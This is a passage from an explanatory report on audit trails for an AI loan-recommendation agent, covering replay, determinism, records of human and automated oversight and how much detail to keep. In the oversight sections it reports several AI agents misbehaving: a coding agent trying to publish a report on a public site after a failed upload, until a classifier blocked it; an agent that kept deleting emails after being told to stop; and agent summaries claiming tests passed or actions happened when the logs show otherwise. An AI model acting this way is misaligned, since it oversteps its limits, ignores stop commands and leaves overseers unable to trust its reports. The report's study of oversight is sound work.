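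Stored activations also create a privacy problem. In Anthropic's tests, natural language autoencoders could reveal traits that the model had inferred from context, such as a user's gender or occupation. A lender that kept activations might therefore hold sensitive inferences about applicants that no one had written down and that the lender could not read or correct.

### Storing what a replay needs

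The lender can avoid most of this storage if someone can recompute the activations, which depend only on the model's weights and the tokens it processed, apart from small rounding differences. A model of this size might have about 70 billion weights, which take up 140 GB as 16-bit numbers. That is as much space as the activations from 11 decisions, and one copy of the weights is enough for every decision that version of the model makes.

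The investigator can run the recorded text, including the agent's own output, through the model in a single pass while software captures the vectors of interest, without having the model generate the text again. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that processing existing tokens this way is typically 10 to 100 times more efficient than generating new ones. An auditor could then apply a J-lens, a probe or a method that did not exist at the time of the refusal.

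A full replay, in which the model writes its output afresh, needs more information:

- the exact weights, identified by a hash, and the numerical format in which the model ran;
- the exact sequence of tokens, because software can divide the same text into tokens in different ways, and the original payslip image if the model processed it directly;
- the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks each token, and the random seed;
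- the versions of the software, the type and number of processors, and whether the system was in a deterministic mode;
- the original result of every tool call, since a live service may now return something else.

A lender that rents its model from a provider cannot keep the weights, so its contract should cover replays and counterfactual tests and require the provider to preserve the weights. If the provider deletes the model, the other items on the list could become useless.

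### Why the same input can produce different outputs

Language models usually pick each token partly at random. A fixed seed makes the random choices repeatable, and a setting called temperature zero makes the model always pick the most probable token. Outputs can still differ between runs because of how computers round numbers.

A machine that keeps only four significant digits can get two different totals when it adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1,000.4 down to 1,000 twice, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it rounds 1,000.8 up to 1,001. Language models add up thousands of numbers at a time, and the order affects the result in the same way.

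The order can change because providers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the processor divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts that researchers at Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main cause in September 2025. Many people had previously blamed parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but the customer can't control which batch the request joins. The agent's answer could therefore depend very slightly on how busy the provider was at 10:42.

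Gond and colleagues measured the effect with an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then repeated them under a realistic load and compared the first 512 tokens of each answer. The two versions commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, and sometimes throughout. But once one token differed, the rest of the answer usually diverged almost immediately, because the model generates each token based on the ones before it.

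For the loan decision, rounding would matter most where two tokens had nearly equal probabilities. It would be unlikely to change a recommendation to which the model had assigned a probability of 0.97. But it could change an earlier, closer choice, perhaps whether to mention a smaller loan, and so change the text that followed.

Thinking Machines Lab's solution makes the processor add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted it, but it can be slow. In one test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 ordinary requests generated 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the whole batch slowed to about 415 tokens a second.

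LLM-42 generates text at normal speed and then checks it. It recalculates a fixed number of recent tokens at a time, so that it always adds numbers in the same order, and releases the tokens only if the results match. If they don't, it returns to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and the overhead fell mainly on the requests that required repeatability. *CoRun* (2026) also argues that full independence from batch size is stronger than necessary, and relies on scheduling and on padding batches to a standard size.

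Providers can therefore make output repeatable in practice, with some trade-offs. The repeatable mode has to be on when the system makes the original decision, because a deterministic replay of an ordinary run would give the same answer every time, but not necessarily the original one. Even with it on, a different type of processor or a software update could change the order of the sums. If all these details match and the output still differs, the investigator learns that the record is either wrong or missing a setting that mattered.

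### Which internal evidence to keep

The lender should keep the component graph for every decision, with the exact values that passed between components. This record costs little to keep, can be read without a specialist, and is the only evidence discussed here that would have led directly to the payslip. The lender should be more selective about keeping evidence from inside the models.

| Evidence | When to keep it | Mainly for | What to state with it |
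|---|---|---|---|
| Component graph | Every decision | All six reviewers, with the applicant seeing at least the income used | Which links software logged and which someone inferred |
| Shares of the score | Every scored application | Operator, internal investigator, auditor | Method and reference values; the inputs may be wrong |
| Replay information | Every decision, with one copy of the weights per version | Internal investigator, auditor, experts for a court | Whether inference was deterministic, and how many reruns matched |
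| J-lens lists, probe results and features | When somebody investigates | Specialists working for the provider, an auditor or a regulator | Layer, token, method version and results of interventions |
| Raw activations | Serious disputes, if the provider is about to withdraw the model | The same specialists | Layers and tokens covered; possible sensitive inferences |

For the last two rows, a lender that rents its model would have to rely on the provider. Routine storage of activations is hard to justify at present, given the cost and the failure rates. If the weights have to be deleted, storing the activations from one or two layers at the point of the recommendation would take only a few tens of kilobytes, though nobody could be sure of having chosen the right layers.

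An entry based on internal evidence should describe the measurement before interpreting it. For example, a specialist might write: "J-lens, layer 48 of 80, last token before the recommendation: 'low' ranked third. Replacing it with 'high' changed the recommendation in 11 of 20 runs; replacing an unrelated word changed it in 1 of 20." These invented results would be good evidence that something the model represented as "low" contributed to the refusal. They would not show whether that was the income or the score, and if "low" had been missing from the list, the specialist could not have concluded that neither the income nor the score mattered.

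## Recording what human and automated supervisors did

The record of loan LN-04417 has one line about supervision, a note that a loan officer confirmed the refusal without changes. The note doesn't show whether the officer read the file, so the lender has to record supervision as carefully as the agent's steps.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when they see a risk. It separates real-time oversight, where someone can change or stop a single output, from slower work such as retraining a model after a pattern of errors. A decision's record mostly covers real-time oversight, including anything automated monitors did. But if the lender later rewrites its agent's instructions after discovering that the agent misreads payslips, the records of the affected decisions should refer to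 that change.

### What to record about each action

Every entry needs to record who or what acted, with what authority, what information they had, the output before and after they acted, the reason, and the time taken.

The record of a person's authority should include the options that the software offered. Gaube and colleagues point out that people can intervene only if they understand that something is wrong and have the power to change it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* gives the example of Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which has one kind of human check in which a person simply approves a proposed action, and another in which the person takes control and can change the details or add information before the action runs. An entry that said only "human review" would not show which check was used. For an automated monitor, the record should include its version, its threshold, the data it could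 read and whether it could block an action or only report it.

| Action | Example at the lender | Detail that is easy to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The officer confirms a refusal | What was on the screen |
| Rejection | The officer sends a recommendation back | What the agent did next |
| Modification | The officer changes a refusal to an offer of €10,000 | The version before the change |
| Escalation | The officer passes the case to a senior colleague | Whether the colleague replied |
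| Deferral | The officer waits for a second payslip | Who must resume the case, and when |
| Automatic block | Software stops the agent from emailing an applicant | The email it tried to send, and the rule that stopped it |
| Monitor alert | A monitor flags an unusually low income for the applicant's job | Who received the alert |
| Shutdown | A manager stops the agent | When the agent last acted |
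| Unanswered alert | Nobody opens the alert before the refusal goes out | The deadline that passed |

Each rejection or block should link to the agent's next attempt, because a rejection can be hard to interpret without the events that followed it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, one interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then continued with another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit they had tried to set.

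Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar case with an automated supervisor. In auto mode, a separate classifier checks each action of the company's coding agent before it runs. When an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked it. A log of completed actions would omit both the attempt and the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval, so each entry also needs to show which mode was active.

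The record of a shutdown should include both when someone gave the command and when the system stopped, because the system may keep acting in between. The OpenClaw agent, for example, kept deleting emails after its user told it to stop.

People don't log the alerts they overlook, so software has to do it. The lender could give every alert a deadline and have the software add an "unanswered" entry when the deadline passes. The record should also show that the monitor was running, since a monitor that someone has switched off produces no alerts, just like one that found nothing wrong.

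### The override rules and the 40-second confirmation

Solozobov's Decision Event Schema has a group of fields for human overrides, with five types: approval, rejection, modification, escalation and deferral. If an override changes software's output, the record must contain the original output, the new output, the time, the person and a reason. If no override occurred, it must omit both outputs and the time. When a person made the original decision, the record must contain the person and the reason whether or not there was an override. The schema identifies people by pseudonyms by default, and has a field for how long they took to act.

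These rules don't settle how to classify the officer's confirmation. "Approval" is one of the override types, but Solozobov describes the new output as what the person decided "instead". The lender could record the confirmation in at least three ways.

| How the lender classifies it | What the schema then requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No override, because nothing changed | Nothing about the officer | The officer can vanish from the record |
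| An override of the type "approval" | Both outputs, time, person and reason | Both outputs are "refuse", and the lender's count of overrides includes cases where nobody disagreed |
| A human decision that followed a recommendation | Person and reason | The agent's recommendation needs its own linked record |

It seems best to treat this as a human decision, because the lender authorised the agent only to recommend. Doing so also makes up for the schema's lack of a field for what a reviewer saw, since the schema has a list of inputs for each decision, and the inputs to the officer's decision were whatever the officer had on the screen. This is another reason for the lender to make that list mandatory.

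With invented details, the officer's part of the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Linked record | Agent's recommendation to refuse, LN-04417 |
| Person and authority | Officer R-118; may confirm, change or escalate recommendations on loans up to €25,000 |
| Shown on the screen | Summary, layout 4: income €2,400 (no source given), loan €20,000, score 0.61, threshold 0.65, "refuse" |
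| Available but not opened | Payslip, through a link |
| Output | Refuse |
| Reason | "Income too low for this amount", chosen from a list |
| Time | 40 seconds; the officer's 31st review that day |

An auditor who read only "approved by a loan officer" would probably assume that somebody had checked the income. The longer entry shows that the officer saw the wrong figure and didn't open the document with the right one. It also shows that the screen didn't indicate that software had extracted the figure, a fault in the lender's design that would affect every officer who used the screen.

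### Why "approved by a human" proves little

A person who confirms a recommendation has often seen only the summary, score or shortlist that the software prepared. TechTarget gives the example of a recruiter reading an AI summary of an interview, and asks what the summary left out of the candidate's answers. An investigator can answer that question only if the employer kept both the summary and the transcript.

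*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that a software agent's action may not itself contain the information someone needs to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command to run `setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. The paper analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request for approval was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effects.

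The agent may also carry out a different action from the one the person approved. The record should therefore contain the request exactly as the person saw it and the action that followed, so that a reviewer can compare them. A link to live data is not enough, because the data may change. As with prompt templates, the lender can store each screen layout once and keep only the values with each decision.

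The quality of the review matters under UK data protection law. Article 22A of the UK GDPR, as quoted by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, under the ICO's draft guidance the reviewer should act while the decision can still change, have the power to change it, understand the system and take the relevant data into account. Every decision about a person needs this kind of review, so spot checks would not be enough. The officer's entry covers most of these points, though the lender would have to prove the officer's training separately. It is doubtful that the officer took the relevant data into account, given the unopened payslip.

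Keystone Law (2026) reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions.

### How often people accept a wrong recommendation

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which it would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed.

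Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Boredom may explain some of the decline during a session, though real reviewers also get bored.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Neither figure measures how carefully they review the agent's work, because most of the requests are probably harmless, and someone may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different one.

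People without software backgrounds did somewhat better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants supervised a simulated agent handling everyday tasks. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions, or 40%.

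Participants in another group in Yan's experiment first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. About 60% of the excessive actions went ahead, nearly all because the participants approved them when asked. A policy that requires human approval is therefore weak evidence of careful review, even when the reviewers wrote the policy themselves.

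Wrong AI suggestions also mislead experienced people, though less often than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong this often, so the effect may differ in practice.

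The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample exceeded 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with advice, they abandoned a correct judgement 38 times (7%) and corrected a mistake 29 times. The 7% figure is not directly comparable with the mammogram results, because the 560 assessments include some where the advice was right. Time pressure didn't make the experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

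The researchers could count changes of mind only because they had each expert's first judgement. The lender could collect similar evidence by asking officers to enter their own view before seeing the recommendation, at least for a sample of cases.

In the study closest to the loan case, participants often rejected the AI system's advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, paid 1,411 banking and human resources professionals to choose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs. Even when the system graded one applicant two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the advice. When they departed from it, they partly followed their own preferences about gender and nationality. The advice still had some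 influence, since a system that favoured men turned participants' slight preference for women into discrimination against women.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, also found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that most overrides by lenders are no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage. *Man and machine* (2026), however, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed an algorithm's recommendations, possibly because they were better at picking out what mattered in the case reports. Overrides need as much scrutiny as approvals, and a large number of them does not prove that supervision is good.

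*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, and four that did not. Some of this disagreement probably comes from who took part, since the bias was weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Solozobov's rules demand a reason only for overrides if the lender classifies a confirmation as "no override", so an officer who agrees clicks once, while one who disagrees has to write an explanation. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove that incentive to agree.

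### Signs of an empty review

An audit trail covering many decisions can show patterns that suggest nobody is really reviewing them, though each pattern can also have an innocent explanation.

Near-total approval is the most obvious sign, but good recommendations produce it too. Suppose 30 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. An officer who rejects exactly those 30 approves 97%, as does one who rejects 30 at random and catches, on average, about one of the wrong ones. To tell them apart, the lender needs to know which recommendations were wrong, perhaps from later complaints or a second review of a random sample. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that repeated approval may also reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. The lender therefore shouldn't treat it as evidence that staff trust the agent and would be happy to let it act alone.

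Very short review times are more informative when the lender compares them with the amount of material. Adults read about 240 words a minute, so an officer could read about 160 words in 40 seconds, which would cover the summary screen but not a ten-page file. A short time can be innocent if the case was simple or the officer had read the file earlier in another program. Long times can also mislead, since an officer may leave a case open during lunch. Changes in review times over a working day are worth checking too, because the testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer dangerous commands as the requests accumulated.

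An officer who gives the same reason in case after case may be copying it, but the lender may also have supplied standard phrases or required a particular legal wording. Similar cases can also have the same reason. A better test is whether the reasons fit the files. "Income too low" would be hard to explain innocently on the file of a high earner who was refused because of missed payments. The lender could also check how often an officer's reason repeats the agent's, as the officer's reason did in LN-04417.

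None of these patterns proves much alone. A stronger test is to plant known errors, much as Anthropic did, and count how many each reviewer finds. An officer who normally catches 90% of errors has less than a 1% chance of missing five or more out of ten planted ones. The lender would have to tell staff that it runs such tests, and make sure that a planted error never affects a real applicant.

### Surveillance and defensive writing

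An obvious drawback of recording supervisors in this detail is that it also monitors employees. A manager could use the review times to rank officers by speed, which would encourage the hasty approvals the record is meant to expose. Officers who know a court may read their reasons might write only what protects them, or escalate every difficult case. If short reviews look suspicious, they might leave each file open for three minutes without reading any more of it.

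Part of the answer is to record the software more closely than the person. A record of what was on the screen, including the available options, and which documents the officer opened is enough to interpret the 40 seconds. Webcam images or a log of every keystroke would add little and be far more intrusive. The lender can also follow Solozobov's default of pseudonyms, look for patterns across a team first, and identify an individual only to investigate a specific complaint or a serious pattern. Pseudonyms offer little protection in a branch with two loan officers, where everyone can guess who R-118 is.

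A detailed record can also protect the officer. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor oversight arrangements make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. If the file contained only "confirmed by R-118", the officer would be the easiest person to blame for the refusal. A record that includes the screen layout and the suspended second reading of the income shows that other people's choices contributed to it.

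Defensive writing is harder to prevent. A list of standard reasons with an optional comment gives officers fewer chances to write defensively, but it produces the repetitive entries that look like empty review. Officers may be more candid if the lender gives them something useful in return. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI system, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out to be right. The lender could use the audit trail to provide both, and could promise not to use review times in performance ratings. But it could not rule out a court asking for an officer's comments, so some officers will keep writing defensively.

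## Choosing between a concise, an intermediate and a deep record

Record LN-04417 now contains a payslip, several prompts, the agent's full text, a component graph and a description of the officer's screen. Few people will want to read all of it, and the lender may not want to keep that much for every applicant. The lender can record the same decision at three levels of detail, each of which lets a reviewer establish something different.

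| Level | Contents for LN-04417 | What a reviewer can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Concise: outcome and main reason | Refused on 12 March 2026; main reason: affordability; a loan officer confirmed | That the lender made the decision, when, and what kind of reason it gave |
| Intermediate: inputs, steps and supervision | Monthly income of €2,400, which the agent extracted from the payslip; loan of €20,000; score of 0.61 against a threshold of 0.65; agent recommended refusal; officer R-118 confirmed after 40 seconds without opening the payslip | Whether each step followed from the one before, and whether anyone checked it |
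| Deep: full traces and, where kept, model internals | The payslip, which shows €4,200; the model call that returned €2,400; all prompts, tool calls and the chain of thought; the officer's screen; replay information | Whether the inputs were right, and how the system behaves when someone runs it again |

The concise record would be the same if the applicant really earned €2,400. A reviewer could use it to count refusals for affordability or to check that the refusal letter gave the same reason, but not to check whether that reason was correct.

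The intermediate record is enough for the applicant, who knows what she earns. An auditor who doesn't know her income would find that every step follows from the one before. The auditor can use the note about the unopened payslip to decide where to look next, but only the deep record contains both income figures.

### Deriving the shorter records from the deep one

The lender should write the deep record first and have software produce the other two from it. If separate components wrote the three records, the records could disagree, and a reviewer couldn't tell which was right. For the intermediate record, the software could copy the income, the score and the threshold. For the concise record, it could find the input that lowered the score most, which was the income, and look up the matching category, "affordability".

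Each entry in the concise and intermediate records should include the identifier of the deep entry it came from. These shorter records should also include a hash of the deep record, so that a reviewer can confirm the records belong together. After a correction, the software should issue new versions of the shorter records and keep the old ones.

The links need to lead to a particular item, not a folder. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking the work of web-browsing agents, points out that users can verify an agent's summary only by going back to what the agent did. If the sources and the trace are in separate places, users have to find the relevant part and work out the connection themselves. In the intermediate record, "€2,400" should therefore link to the line of the payslip that the agent read and to the model call that returned the figure.

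It would be easier to ask the agent for a summary, and many coding agents already write one when they finish a task. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a summary referred to about one in 11 of the agent's actions. This is partly unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical summary made four claims. But some summaries were also inaccurate. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files and never run a test. Another said it had created a request to merge its code, but the log contained no such action.

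The summaries also tended to describe what the agent had planned instead of what it did. When an agent followed its plan, its summary matched the log, but the further it departed from the plan, the more its summary resembled the plan. The study doesn't establish why this happens, and it covers only coding agents, most of them running in one product. Still, a similar fault would be serious in a loan record. If the agent had planned to check the income against a second document and then skipped that step, its summary might say it had checked.

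A second model may not catch such errors. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the logs supported the claims that simple matching rules could not settle, then judged 99 of those claims by hand. The model accepted 67% of them and the human coder accepted 36%, so the model accepted too many of the agents' claims. Neither figure can be used as an overall error rate, because these were the harder claims.

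Fixed templates avoid most of this, but their prose is stiff. If the lender wants a model to write the summary instead, the lender's software should reject any sentence that doesn't link to an entry in the deep record. A sentence such as "the income was verified" should have to link to the action that verified it, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend for claims about outcomes. LN-04417 has no such action, so the software would reject the sentence.

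### Whether more detail helps people find errors

A deep record contains the evidence of an error, but somebody still has to notice it. Doubts that anyone will are older than today's language models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. Everyone was shown the same predictions, but only some participants could also see the formula behind them.

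Participants who saw a formula with only two inputs were better at guessing what the model would predict, but seeing the formula made them worse at correcting a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who could see the bathroom figure in the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not.

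Participants who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments when they had to estimate every price before they saw the model. When participants got a note that the apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Information overload is a plausible explanation for that disadvantage, since the formula gave people more to read and they overlooked how unusual the apartment was. The participants were members of the public judging a small model, so a trained loan officer might do better.

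Newer studies of agents have found similar problems. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, an agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common fault, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, although the full trace was on the screen.

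The researchers then tried three kinds of summary, each with links to screenshots. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 52% with a short text containing citations. They did best, at 65%, with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though this also took them longest. People who missed an error often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The three summaries came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

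Finally, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace, much as this section recommends for audit records. Participants who found an error took about 230 seconds with this design, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% against 73%. Participants who missed an error were more confident with the new design, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale against 3.6. These figures are rough because there were so few participants, but they are a reason not to expect too much from links. The green tick beside a completed requirement may have contributed to the false confidence, because the researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account. A tick beside "income taken from payslip" would have had the same fault in the loan case.

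The form of the detail matters as well as the amount. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people examples of reasoning in six formats and planted an error in some of the examples. Participants preferred formats that started with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at noticing and locating errors in plain step-by-step text. With the formats they preferred, they also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often, and they combined high trust with little willingness to check. A lender that chose a layout by asking its officers which one they preferred could easily choose one that made errors harder to find.

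Raw text can be hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people found the unedited reasoning of the DeepSeek R1 model more demanding and frustrating than summaries of it. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that long chains of thought were repetitive, and they had trouble following when the model went back to correct itself. A better display can at least help people work faster. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people answered questions about a coding agent's work in 44 seconds on average with a structured view, compared with 99.7 seconds with the ordinary log, though the paper was testing its own tool.

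Readers find missing information particularly hard to spot. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on explanations with different kinds of error. Readers missed the error and relied heavily on the answer in 27.5% of trials when the explanation left something out, compared with 14.5% when it contained a contradiction. This is a drawback for concise records, which are short because they leave information out.

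The lender should design each level of the record around comparisons. The intermediate record could show the extracted income beside an image of the relevant payslip line, with a note that nobody had compared the two. This adds very little to read and lets the reader see the discrepancy. An officer or auditor could then open the deep record with a specific question in mind.

### Three published schemes

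The Decision Event Schema has three evidence tiers that are similar, but not identical, to the levels used here. Solozobov estimates a lightweight record at 200–500 bytes, a sampled one at 2–5 KB and a full one at 5–20 KB. The lightweight record has an outcome but normally no reason, so it holds less than a concise record. The full record contains every group of fields in the schema, but not the complete text of an agent's work or the documents it read, so it is closer to a thorough intermediate record than to a deep one.

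The sampled tier is for decisions that cross some threshold, such as high risk or low confidence, rather than for a random selection. The full tier is for high-stakes or unusual decisions. In high-risk systems, the sampled tier is the recommended minimum, and an alert or a human override calls for the full tier. Neither occurred in the loan case, so unless the lender classed the loan as high-stakes, the schema would have stored the €2,400 without the fuller record. The schema requires a completeness label, which lets an auditor tell an intentionally short record from one with missing data.

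The tiers exist because a system that makes decisions very quickly may not have time to write a full record of each one and protect it against alteration. Solozobov's estimates for five methods of protection account for the larger size of the schema's records, but they are untested.

| Method of protecting the records | Lightweight records per second | Full records per second |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain, one worker | 25–65 | 3–13 |
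| Permissioned blockchain | 1,000–2,000 | 100–300 |
| Merkle tree (a tree of hashes) | 3,000–6,000 | 300–1,000 |
| Hash tree indexed by time | 150,000–350,000 | 15,000–70,000 |
| Secure area inside a processor | 200,000–500,000 | 20,000–100,000 |

The estimates suggest that few lenders could claim full records are too slow to keep. A million decisions a day averages about 12 a second, and every method except a single hash chain should comfortably keep full records at that rate. Solozobov calls the hash-chain figures conservative. Full records become infeasible above roughly 100,000 decisions a second, a rate that might matter for online advertising but not for loans.

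The second scheme is a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, from robots to software that recommends loans. It has a separate scale, from 0 to 5, for each group of readers: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft of the standard and gives shortened versions of two of the scales, worded for robots. The engineering body IEEE later adopted the standard, as *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes.

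| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves | A recording of the situation before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of inputs, commands and outputs |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
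| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Each level includes the ones below it for investigators but not for users, so a designer can offer users the interactive version without the manual. A system may also have a high level for one group and a low one for another. In the paper's example of a hospital cleaning robot, the designers choose level 3 for investigators and write down that a higher level isn't needed because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. The lender's agent reads documents it has never seen before, so the same argument wouldn't justify stopping at level 3 for it.

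A higher level isn't always more useful. At level 3, the loan system would answer "why?" with "the income is too low", which hides the error. At level 4, someone could ask what the system would do with an income of €4,200, learn that the score would pass, and realise that the lender had used a different figure. However, the scheme doesn't fit the applicant well, because the loan officer is the person using the system.

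In *Documentation*, the UK regulator, the ICO, asks organisations to match the detail to the risk, without setting numbered levels. It says that a system recommending films or groceries needs less detail than one used in recruitment. Organisations should document why they chose a given depth of explanation, considering both the system's general risks and the risks to the particular person. They should also organise the material so that people affected by a decision aren't overwhelmed by technical text.

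A lender can combine these schemes. It can use the Decision Event Schema to decide how much to keep about a decision, and the IEEE standard to decide how much each kind of reader needs. The ICO adds a duty to justify the choice in writing, which is only implicit in the other two.

### Rules for choosing a level

The minimum level of record should depend on what is at stake in the decision. Any decision that a person might reasonably contest needs at least an intermediate record, because a concise one can't be tested. If the decision could seriously affect someone's money, health, work or liberty, the organisation should capture a deep record at the time of the decision.

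Whether a decision can be reversed affects how long to keep its record. A lender can reconsider a refused loan if the evidence still exists when the applicant complains. If an agent has deleted a file or sent a payment abroad, the record may be the only remaining evidence of the situation before the action, so it should describe that situation.

A recent change justifies more detailed records than the stakes alone would. When the lender changes its model or instructions, or starts to accept a new type of payslip, nobody yet knows which faults to look for. Deep records of every decision for the first few weeks would let investigators examine faults that no alert was designed to catch. The lender could then reduce the detail if reviewers found few problems.

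Cost is often a weaker objection than it seems. Full records in the Decision Event Schema would take up at most 20 GB for a million decisions, or about 3.6 TB over six months. Documents need much more space. If each application came with 1 MB of scans and traces, a million would fill 1 TB a day. But the invented lender handles only 1,000 applications a day, so its deep records would take up about 180 GB in six months, which fits on a laptop. (Activations are the exception, and the lender has little reason to store them routinely.)

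Privacy is the strongest argument for keeping less. A payslip may show an address, a bank account and union dues, none of which the scoring model used. The lender can black out such details in the stored copy, as long as it leaves the income readable and records what it removed. It can also encrypt the deep record and delete it earlier than the other records. Privacy should usually affect how long the lender keeps the evidence and who can open it, not whether it captures the evidence at all, because evidence that the lender never captured can't help the applicant.

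### What a random sample can catch

An organisation that can't keep every deep record might keep a random sample. Suppose a company makes 1 million decisions a day, keeps full records of 0.1% of them, and has a fault that affects 1 decision in 10,000. If faults occur independently, the chance of holding at least one faulty case in full is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

where *f* is the share of faulty decisions and *n* is the number of full records. After one day, *n* is 1,000 and the chance is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. After 30 days, *n* is 30,000 and the chance is about 95%.

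By then the fault has affected about 3,000 people, and the sample contains about three of them. Reviewers also have to recognise a faulty record when they read it. If they recognise only half of the faulty records they read, the company needs 60 days of records to have the same 95% chance of discovering the problem.

The number of records matters more than the percentage. The same 0.1% would give the invented lender one full record a day. After 30 days, the lender would have a 0.3% chance of having a full record of a faulty case, and that chance would take about 82 years to reach 95%.

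An operator can use a sample to detect a fault, but the sample is nearly useless to an applicant who complains, because there is a 99.9% chance that it doesn't include the decision about her.

### Keeping everything briefly and saving what matters

The alternative is to keep a deep record of each decision for a limited period, and to keep that record permanently, or at least much longer, if something calls for an investigation, usually an alert, an override or a complaint. If an applicant complains five weeks after a refusal, the record will still be available only if the limited period is longer than five weeks.

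| Method | Is the deep record of LN-04417 still there? |
|---|---|
| Random sample of 0.1% | Almost certainly not |
| Deep record only if an alert or override occurs | No, because neither occurred |
| Everything for 7 days, then only triggered cases | No, because the complaint came too late |
| Everything for 90 days, then only triggered cases | Yes |

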